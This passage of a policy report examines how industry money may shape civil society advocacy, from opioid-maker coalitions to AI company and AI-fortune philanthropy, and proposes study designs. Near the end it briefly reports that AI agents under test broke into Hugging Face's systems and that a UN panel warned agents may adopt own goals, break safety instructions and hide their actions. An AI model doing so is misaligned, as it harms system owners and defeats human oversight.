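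The talking points were for the Pain Care Forum, a loose coalition of drug companies, trade associations and dozens of nonprofits with industry funding. A Purdue lobbyist helped found it and coordinated its monthly meetings, where officials from the White House and the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sometimes spoke. In 2016, the Center for Public Integrity and the Associated Press reconstructed the forum's work from hundreds of internal documents, many of which came from a lawsuit by the city of Chicago.

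When the FDA asked for comments on how to reduce misuse of long-acting opioids, the forum helped generate more than 2,000 comments against new barriers to the drugs, according to a 2010 memo by the American Pain Foundation itself. The forum also produced a petition with 4,000 signatures against electronic registries of opioid prescriptions. The FDA had earlier suggested such registries and compulsory training for prescribers, but it settled on optional classes and brochures. Its outside advisers voted 25 to 10 against the plan because they thought it would do little to reduce abuse, but the agency went ahead with it.

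The memo is good evidence that the forum organised the comments, which an official reading 2,000 submissions might have taken for spontaneous. It does not prove that the comments changed the FDA's position. Agency officials said compulsory certification would have been too burdensome and would have disrupted patients' care, and they had heard the same complaint from doctors.

Two documents from 2011 link money directly to advocacy. After Washington State adopted rules on opioid doses, the American Pain Foundation asked at least one drug company for money and warned that other states might follow, The Journal reported. The group, not the company, connected the grant to a policy threat. The same year, Purdue gave the foundation $150,000 to promote a national report on pain through the forum, and the foundation planned briefings for Congress and meetings with federal agencies. Forum members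 had drafted the legislation that led to the report, and nearly half of the experts who wrote it had led groups affiliated with the forum.

Members of the forum also fought the opioid guideline whose comments Lin and colleagues counted. One nonprofit asked congressional leaders to investigate how the CDC had written it. At a meeting of a federal advisory panel on pain, members with ties to the forum called the CDC's approach "horrible" and "shocking". One of the critics, Myra Christopher, held a post at the Center for Practical Bioethics that a $1.5 million gift from Purdue had made possible. She replied that she had been thoroughly vetted and had disclosed her past work. A week after the meeting, the CDC postponed the guideline to allow more comment. The papers establish the gift, the criticism and the order of events, but they don't show that Christopher would have said anything different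 without the gift.

Purdue replied that the forum resembled hundreds of other coalitions in Washington, and that the company also supported groups with different views on opioids. If those groups received similar sums, that would be evidence against the idea that Purdue chose groups for their friendly views. Checking this would require Purdue's full list of grants.

### A coalition at one remove

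A later case shows how a company thought about its distance from the groups it worked with. *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions* (Tavares, Wakefield and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 130 litigation documents about the Alliance for Balanced Pain Management. Mallinckrodt, one of the largest American opioid makers, created the alliance in 2014, the year it told shareholders it was under federal investigation. It recruited established nonprofits, including the American Cancer Society and the American Chronic Pain Association, to a steering committee. Members were expected to lend their names to the alliance's campaigns and to use its messages in their own work.

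In 2016 Mallinckrodt handed the alliance to a nonprofit on the steering committee. A company manager wrote in an email that "the degree of separation from Mallinckrodt" would help people see the alliance as run by its committee rather than its donors. The company kept funding it at a lower level. An official who looked up the alliance after the transfer would have found a nonprofit owner, and would have had to look further back to learn about its origins.

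The same archive shows that in March 2015 Mallinckrodt approved $25,000 for a pain organisation that also joined the alliance. Tavares and colleagues found no evidence that the funding and the decision to join were connected. They also found no financial ties between the company and two other members.

Internal papers can also mislead because some describe plans that never happened, and staff may exaggerate their success to impress their managers. The Pain Care Forum's directories kept listing one medical society for years, although the society's director says he had told the forum it was not a member. The papers also become public late. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the proposed $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and its owners included a requirement to publish more than 30 million further documents, decades after many of the events.

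### Patients who meant what they said

None of this makes the pain groups' members insincere. The American Chronic Pain Association began in 1980 at its founder's kitchen table, long before OxyContin. The founder, who had chronic pain herself, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that she wanted to reach people who believed nobody cared. Few funders were interested in the early years. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How nonprofits helped fuel the opioid crisis* ties the association's later revenue growth to gifts from opioid makers. A company that wanted credible allies would look for this kind of group, with a real cause and very little money.

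Many people in pain also sincerely opposed the 2016 guideline because they feared doctors would cut off drugs that worked for them. The 2022 revision gave prescribers more flexibility, so a company-funded campaign had made at least one argument that the agency later had to take seriously.

The interests of company and patient conflict much more clearly on addiction. People taking opioids needed accurate information about that risk, whereas Purdue profited if they underestimated it. In 2007, the year of the edited talking points, the company pleaded guilty over misleading the public about OxyContin's dangers. The American Pain Foundation's campaign to play down addiction is therefore stronger evidence of capture than any group's opposition to the guideline.

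### How to study AI consultations

A similar study of AI would need more detailed funding data than Bertrand and colleagues had. It should cover direct grants, membership fees, in-kind support and funding from personal fortunes made in AI, as well as gifts from company foundations. The year of a gift is not precise enough, so the analyst should record when the funder and the group first discussed each grant, when the funder committed the money, when the group received it and when renewal was due. The analyst should also record when the authority first made its plans public, because a company cannot choose a grantee for its views on a rule that nobody expects.

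The analyst should build the sample from consultations, choosing a set across several years and countries and listing every civil society group that answered any of them. Groups that skipped some of the consultations belong in the study too, because silence on a funder's main concern may be an effect of the money.

The main outcome should be each group's position on specific questions, such as whether outside audits should be compulsory, and readers should again code the answers without knowing who funds the group. Bertrand and colleagues had at most one comment from each group on each rule, so they could not track a group's answer to the same question over time. A study of AI consultations could, because they often repeat questions. Text similarity would be a poor substitute, because two unrelated groups may submit similar comments if they drafted them with the same chatbot.

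Selection and influence predict different results for several comparisons:

| What the analyst observes | If companies only pick groups that agree | If the money changes positions |
|---|---|---|
| A group's answers to the same question before and after its first grant | No move towards the funder | A move towards the funder |
| Its answers after the grant ends for an unrelated reason | No change | Perhaps a move back |
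| Groups whose grants were settled before anyone expected the rule | No new move towards the funder | A move towards the funder |
| Groups funded by companies that disagree with each other | Each already held its funder's view | Each moves towards its own funder |

The last row uses disputes in which AI companies took opposite sides, as they did over SB 1047. A general change of opinion among nonprofits would move the groups funded by each side in the same direction. If the groups instead moved towards their own funders' positions, that would be hard to explain without the money.

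The most convincing comparison would use a funder's ranking of applicants. Suppose a company foundation scores 100 applications and has money for 40. The groups ranked 36th to 40th are probably much like those ranked 41st to 45th, except that they got the grant. If the funded groups later take the company's side more often, the grant is the likely reason. The analyst would have to combine data from many funding rounds, check that nobody had adjusted the ranking to fund a favourite, and find out whether the unsuccessful groups got the money elsewhere.

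To address the possibility that Greenlining raised, the analyst should also repeat the check with later grants and examine who used an argument first. The analyst should then ask a random sample of funded and unfunded groups for grant applications, drafts and emails, under a promise of confidentiality. Random selection would avoid relying on cases that ended in court. Some groups will refuse, and the analyst should report how many of those were funded.

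The small number of groups may be the biggest obstacle. Suppose that after a grant, 15% of groups move towards their funder's position and 5% move away from it. Among groups without a grant, 5% move each way over the same period. The net effect of the money is 10 percentage points. An analyst would need about 230 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. With 60 of each, an estimate of 10 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24 points. A study of that size could easily find no significant effect even if company money had changed the position of one funded group in ten.

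## Mapping what AI companies give to civil society

Anyone planning such a study first needs to know which groups AI companies fund. The companies' announcements name many recipients and some of the funding conditions. Two programmes for American nonprofits, one from the OpenAI Foundation and one from Anthropic, total $250 million. Most of their named recipients provide services, such as legal aid or food, and have no obvious role in debates about AI rules. OpenAI gives much less to think tanks and other policy groups, but officials are far more likely to hear from these groups.

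### The People-First AI Fund

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. This report counts its gifts as company funding because the two are closely tied. According to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), they shared all but one board member in January 2026, and a 26% stake in the company made up most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion in assets. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, has argued that the stake gives the foundation more to donate when the company succeeds. It also means a rule that cost OpenAI money would make the foundation poorer.

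The OpenAI Foundation has committed $100 million to the People-First AI Fund in two rounds. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups, an average of about $195,000 each. Nearly 3,000 groups had applied, using an OpenAI form with four short questions. The rest of the first $50 million went to health organisations and to the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). In October 2026 the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits that would share the second $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each.

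Most of these grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI products or none. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) generally requires applicants to have an annual budget between $500,000 and $10 million, and it excludes programmes inside larger institutions such as universities or think tanks. According to Kindora (2026), a newsletter about grants, a grant can be at most 10% of a group's annual budget. A group at that limit would depend far less on its funder than the invented Fair Shortlist does, but the limit would not cover money the group received through another OpenAI programme.

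PICO California, a network of faith and community organisations, received $450,000 in the first round. It also belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had campaigned over the company's restructuring. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. The foundation has therefore funded at least one critical group. However, McKellar spoke less than two months after the foundation announced the grants, too soon to tell whether PICO's criticism would soften. He also wanted the foundation to give more, so PICO had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

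### Anthropic's fellows and software

Claude Corps, which Anthropic announced in June 2026, mainly provides staff. Anthropic has committed $150 million to train 1,000 early-career fellows to use its AI model, Claude, and place them with at least 400 nonprofits for a year. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computing, employs the fellows, who earn $85,000 plus benefits. Host organisations also get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits, as Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026.

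This kind of support is easy to underestimate. A year's salary for 1,000 fellows comes to $85 million, while grants of $10,000 to 400 hosts come to $4 million. If Fair Shortlist, which has an income of $1 million, hosted one fellow, its accounts might show only the $10,000 grant, or 1% of its income. Adding the fellow's $85,000 salary to both Anthropic's support and the group's total resources raises the share to almost 9%, not counting the credits.

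A host may also keep depending on Anthropic after the fellow leaves, because the systems the fellow built will probably run on Claude. Varela, in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, points out that AI companies are making such offers while funding cuts have left many nonprofits overstretched. These nonprofits have few other sources of help.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, told Gamboa that the public should define AI companies' charitable duties because the companies cannot be trusted to do it themselves. Jennifer Blatz, who runs the education network StriveTogether, was thrilled to be getting two fellows and hoped they would make her network's use of AI more consistent. Both views are reasonable. A host has more to lose by annoying the company that sent its fellows if those fellows are useful.

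Anthropic has named nine hosts, including a food bank, a YMCA and a marine conservation group. Only Heartland Forward, which works on economic growth in the middle of the United States, is plainly a policy organisation. On the same day, Anthropic also promised $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs, starting with research, and published policy proposals on the subject. The recipients of the research money may produce evidence for or against those proposals, so their identity matters more to an official than the food bank's.

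### Newsrooms, unions and universities

Newsrooms seldom comment on draft rules, but they influence which groups and arguments officials hear about. OpenAI has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, counts $25 million in cash from OpenAI to US newsrooms over the last few years. That is many times what Microsoft or Google gave, and Anthropic had given nothing by October 2026. He does not object to how newsrooms are using the money, and he opposes vetting donors for their politics, but he urges caution about a funder of this size.

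Much of the money passes through intermediaries, so a newsroom's list of funders may not mention OpenAI. Tofel discloses that two of these intermediaries, the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project, are occasional consulting clients of his. In September 2026, OpenAI promised Lenfest's AI fellowships another $10 million, half of it in product credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

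Some newsrooms also sell to the companies. Axios has a paid content deal with OpenAI, and its chief executive defended the deal as a sale at a fair price in Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). But a newsroom can fear losing a customer as much as a donor. Axios is also helping Lenfest train local journalists with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Funders other than companies also have an interest in the coverage. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend that amount on AI journalism.

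Unions comment on AI rules more often than newsrooms do. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train teachers to use AI. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) lists the union as a partner. The union also takes positions on AI in schools, where its members may want limits on products those companies sell. An official could check whether the union has said less about such limits since 2025, relative to teachers' unions without such funding.

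AI companies give universities research grants. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* lists 2025 grants of $950,000 each from OpenAI's nonprofit to the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University for research on controlling highly capable AI. OpenAI also started a $2 million programme of grants for research on AI's harms. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, some critics called the programme "grantwashing" and feared that small grants would give researchers conflicts of interest while the largest risks went unstudied. Such grants matter for governance when recipients later sit on expert panels, because officials may see only the university's name and not the company's funding.

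### Which recipients speak on AI rules

The gifts that matter most for rule-making are among the smallest. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (August 2026), OpenAI announced grants for 14 projects on economic opportunity and on society's resilience to AI. It is giving $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Ten of the 14 recipients are think tanks or other policy organisations, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Centre for European Policy Studies.

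| Programme | Size | Recipients | Do they speak on AI rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, both rounds | $100 million | More than 350 US nonprofits | A few, such as PICO California |
| Claude Corps | $150 million | At least 400 US nonprofits | One of the nine that Anthropic named |
| OpenAI's support for newsrooms | $25 million in cash | US newsrooms, often through intermediaries | Rarely, but they report on the debate |
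| Teachers' AI academy | $23 million from three companies | American Federation of Teachers | Yes, on AI in schools |
| OpenAI's policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 projects in several countries | Ten of the 14 |

The rows overlap because Tofel's figure for newsrooms includes some People-First grants. Even so, the policy grants are less than 1% of the $250 million in the first two rows.

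The Abundance Institute, one of the ten policy organisations, is using its grant to study how US states can supply enough electricity for data centres. Neil Chilson testified for the institute at the December 2026 House hearing and pointed to a regulator's existing powers. The grant is for a different subject, and the institute may have held its view long before receiving it. Officials weighing the testimony should still know about the grant, and should check OpenAI's own position on mandatory safeguards.

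For a large think tank, $71,000 is a small part of the budget, so these grants probably don't make think tanks depend much on OpenAI's money, but they could still affect what the think tanks work on. The grants follow up a policy paper that OpenAI published in April 2026, and applicants proposed projects to test, challenge or build on its ideas. OpenAI says it wants its assumptions challenged, and a project such as the Tax Foundation's study of how to tax an economy with more AI could reach conclusions the company dislikes. But none of the 14 project summaries mentions developers' legal liability or compulsory safety testing. A fund for economic and resilience ideas might reasonably leave those topics out, and other funders may pay for that work. The results are due in 2027, and officials will then be able to see how many projects disagree with OpenAI.

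Grants to service groups also deserve some attention, because those groups know the people whom AI systems affect. One People-First recipient, JustFix, helps tenants in New York deal with eviction, and others give legal aid or help people claim disability benefits. A state proposing a rule on software that screens tenants or decides benefit claims would want to hear from these groups. The fund also supports arts organisations and newsrooms, some of which have an interest in how AI companies use copyrighted work. The greater risk is that grant recipients will stay silent, rather than that they will praise OpenAI in comments to officials.

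Companies can also pay for a campaign on one proposal, as OpenAI did with a child safety coalition in California. Founders can donate their own money too. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

### Advisory bodies that companies set up

A company can also give nonprofits a place in a forum that it funds. The oldest prominent example is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 so that companies, academics and civil society groups could work out good practice together. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role in the body was shrinking. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables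 mass surveillance, which conflicted with the Partnership's approach.

That is one member's judgement, and other civil society groups stayed. But Access Now had seen the body from the inside and gave up its seat, which makes its account more convincing than praise from a group that still wanted one. A long list of nonprofit members on such a body shows only that they joined, so an official who sees one should ask what those members have changed.

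OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission offers a clearer test, because its recommendations can be compared with what the company did. OpenAI convened the temporary commission in spring 2025, when it was considering how to restructure. The members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had led a large health foundation in California. They held public forums across the state and gave non-binding advice on how OpenAI should use its charitable assets.

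The commission recommended a community fund, and OpenAI created the $50 million People-First AI Fund. The commission also called for a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the company's commercial interests, which would have reduced the company's control. OpenAI had done much less about this by January 2026, when the nonprofit and the company still had almost identical boards. The commission had disbanded by then, so it could not press the point.

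### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can pressure nonprofits as well as fund them. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of Eyes on OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI wanted internal communications about the groups' organising and funding, and was looking for ties to Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival AI company, was suing OpenAI over the restructuring.

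That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, complained about a subpoena from OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side without fully disclosing its funders, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was involved. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode. He also objected to OpenAI's request for Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that the group had supported.

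Kwon's question was fair. Officials would want to know if a competitor were secretly paying a company's critics, just as they would if the company were paying its supporters. But a list of donors would largely answer that question. Messages about a state bill are much less relevant to Musk's lawsuit, and a company could learn from them how its opponents plan their campaigns.

Members of the coalition told the Chronicle that they saw the subpoenas as intimidation and an attempt to damage their credibility by hinting at ties to Musk. Ross, who had served on OpenAI's commission, called the subpoenas "distressing". Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to respond, and a small one may decide that the next critical letter is not worth the expense. The subpoenas did not silence the coalition, which was still active in January 2026 and planning further campaigns. It is harder to know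 whether they deterred groups that were considering joining.

### What research on the AI industry has found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking how the industry tries to influence that policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Experts identified lobbying and other advocacy in 13 interviews, and the industry's influence over academic research in 10.

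Interviewees discussed grants to civil society mainly as an extension of the problem in academia. Three thought that think tanks could face similar pressures to universities. A former congressional staffer described something very close to selection, saying that companies can support people who sincerely agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". Most of the experts did not think that the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

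These interviews are useful for finding channels of influence that leave few public records, but they are a poor guide to which channels matter most. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some to mention channels they would not otherwise have raised, and the sample was not random. Political giving has also changed since 2024. Experts in only four interviews identified donations and gifts to policymakers as important, but by September 2026 AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

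*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Pairs of researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances; only 11 articles had none.

The 249 instances are reported actions, not cases in which a company captured a regulator. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Birhane and colleagues also include actions such as disregarding privacy or copyright law, which may be serious without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues state that their study cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

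How often Birhane and colleagues found lobbying depended heavily on which articles they used. They took 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found lobbying in 40% of the articles from their collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The first figure partly reflects what people interested in capture had noticed and saved, and the second partly reflects what Reuters chose to report in certain months, so neither is an estimate of how often AI companies lobby.

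The readers also disagreed a good deal at first. Paired readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped instances they could not agree on. This made the final labelling more careful, but another team using the same list might well get different counts.

Neither study can show whether company grants affect what civil society groups say about AI, because neither team compared the positions of groups with and without AI company money. The list of 27 mechanisms includes paying for research and education but has no separate entry for grants to advocacy groups. Small grants to think tanks seldom make the news, so a count of news stories would miss most of them. Birhane and colleagues found little academic research on capture by AI companies specifically, and most of the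 existing work came from advocacy groups, which have their own positions in these disputes.

If OpenAI's reviewers scored the applications to the first People-First round, the company may already have the data to compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. However, few of these groups comment on AI rules. Many of the more than 400 people and organisations that applied for OpenAI's policy grants probably do, but with 14 winners, a comparison could detect only a very large effect.

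## Assessing groups funded from AI fortunes

Some AI safety nonprofits, which work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, refuse all company money. They may still depend on donors who grow richer when AI companies do, and such a donor's aims are harder to work out than a company's.

### Who pays for AI safety groups

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to give away their fortune. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and has asked other donors to join in. Transformer, whose main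 funder is Coefficient, quotes this acknowledgement in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The exact share is hard to calculate because individual donors don't have to publish their gifts.

Some of this money pays for work that officials rely on. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that such organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

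Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors and used to attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but did not name the nonprofit. Bass (2026), a Substack author who accuses Anthropic of building a "regulatory capture machine", says the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds the stake. Bass calculates that the shares rose in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now make up most of the foundation's portfolio.

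Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. Other early investors also give to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, helped found the Future of Life Institute and has funded many smaller groups.

Anthropic's staff could soon outspend all of these donors. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price of its first share sale in November 2026. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half of Anthropic's approximately 5,300 employees take part in its donation-matching programme. The company added three dollars for every dollar that early employees gave. If an employee donates $100,000 in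 shares on those terms, the charity gets $400,000, of which $300,000 is company funding. But the charity's accounts might list the whole sum under the employee's name or a donor-advised fund.

Anthropic also plans a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price. The company will own the fund, so its grants will be company funding. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but the fund might still be able to pay a think tank for research.

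### The $40 billion projection

Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion. Berger compares the total to four or five Gates Foundations, but says it would be less than a tenth of all American giving.

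Both assumptions could be wrong. If donors spent 5% a year, or if the shares lost half their value, the figure would be $18.5 billion. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI, and many of its employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger says Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much of the money it will handle, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide separately.

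Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention. But AI policy is a small field. If 1% of $40 billion went to groups working on AI rules, they would get $400 million a year, or 11 times Redwood's grant.

### What a donor's shares mean for a grantee

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of what those companies are worth. If the shares fall, there will be less money for scrutiny. Moving shares from a person to a nonprofit stops the donor from getting richer, but if the nonprofit pays for grants, the grant budget still rises and falls with the share price.

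Concern for Anthropic's share price is a weak reason for a policy group to stay quiet, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a group has an income of $1 million and gets half of it from a foundation that keeps 60% of its assets in Anthropic shares. If the share price falls by 1%, the foundation loses 0.6% of its assets. If it cuts its grants in proportion, the group loses $3,000. A critical report by a small nonprofit would rarely move the price by even 1%.

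If a rule halved the company's value, the foundation would lose 30% of its assets and the group would lose $150,000. But the group could lose the full $500,000 if it annoyed the foundation. Fear of offending a donor therefore seems a more plausible source of pressure than concern for the stock price, though Bass argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cannot afford to disrupt the growth of Anthropic's stock.

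Moskovitz's shares indicate what would make his foundation richer, but not necessarily what he wants, so it is unclear what would offend him. He has written publicly that he worries Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too quickly for society to control. A grantee that wanted to please him might therefore criticise the company more.

Some recipients restrict whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from the developers of the most advanced AI and currently also from their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had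 not published a policy on gifts from those companies' staff when Transformer checked in early 2026.

These policies mostly cover direct gifts. A group that refuses donations from an Anthropic employee could still receive that employee's money through a fund run by Coefficient, which has invited outside donors into its funds since its reorganisation. Coefficient wants more funders partly to correct its blind spots. But if most of the new funders work at Anthropic, AI safety groups will have many more donors without becoming much more independent, for the same reason that funding from six sellers of screening software gave Hiring Watch little protection.

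### What critics and defenders expect

Some critics believe these groups raise alarms that help Anthropic. Crozier (2026) makes this case in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Bass argues that warnings about AI make Anthropic's models look powerful and lead toward rules that would burden the company less than its competitors.

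Other critics expect the groups to go easy on Anthropic. Transformer quotes a commenter on an effective altruism forum who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has strongly shaped AI safety.) Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

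Defenders answer that the donors held these views before the AI fortunes existed, which is largely true. Coefficient's predecessor was using money from Facebook to fund AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Berger recalls that people found the subject "really weird" at the time. Defenders also say that the groups oppose the companies when it matters.

The three accounts lead to different predictions:

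| What to look at | If the groups promote Anthropic's interests | If the groups go easy on their funders | If the groups follow their own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of Anthropic | Rare | Rarer than from similar groups without this money | About as common as from similar groups |
| Rules that would cost Anthropic money | Groups oppose or ignore them | Groups support them less firmly than similar groups do | Groups support them if they fit earlier positions |
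| A group's position after its first grant | Moves towards Anthropic's proposals | Softens on Anthropic only | Does not move because of the grant |

A growing number of warnings about AI would not help to choose between these accounts. More money pays for more staff and publications, so the warnings would multiply even if every writer were sincere.

The donors' early interest in AI safety is good evidence that they did not invent their concerns to protect an investment. It does not address Elmore's complaint, which is about who gets funded. If Coefficient funds people who want companies to test their models and turns down people who want development to stop, officials will hear far more about testing than about stopping. A funder can have honest reasons for that choice, such as thinking a halt is unrealistic. Karnofsky has argued for work that gets companies to reduce risk without slowing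 them down.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

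The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that CAIS had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed. The two accounts give different impressions of whose initiative it was.

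CAIS is a useful test because critics have named it as part of the network that supposedly works for Anthropic. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* lists CAIS among the "front groups" of a set of donors centred on Moskovitz. Yet CAIS attacked Anthropic's reputation for safety just before the largest share sale in history, and made the same complaint about self-serving regulation as the critics. A front group for Anthropic would be unlikely to do either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

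The statement is weaker evidence against the idea that groups spare their funders, because its strength depends on how much of CAIS's income comes from AI fortunes. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS several million dollars in general support in 2022 and 2023, when Anthropic was worth far less. If Coefficient or Anthropic employees still provide much of CAIS's budget, CAIS took a risk, and the statement strongly supports the defenders' case. If they provide little, it shows only that a group with little to lose spoke freely. An official could settle this by asking CAIS for its main donors and their shares of its income in 2025 and 2026.

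The list of signatories has the same limitation. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed, but Transformer had already predicted that MIRI would get little of the new Anthropic money. A fairer test would compare how often leaders signed at groups that expect a lot of that money and at groups that expect none. It would have to leave out groups that evaluate Anthropic's models, since they may avoid such statements to appear neutral.

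Some signatories have business interests of their own. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company, also signed. A statement that singles out one company could help its rivals. This is no reason to dismiss the statement, but an official who asks about Anthropic money should also ask about competitors' money.

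If the donors end grants at renewal to groups that signed but keep funding similar groups, others will learn to be careful, as they could from Peabody Coal's treatment of the St. Louis NAACP. If the grants continue, the defenders' account becomes more convincing.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (25 September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

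Four days before that report, the UN Scientific Panel on AI had published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

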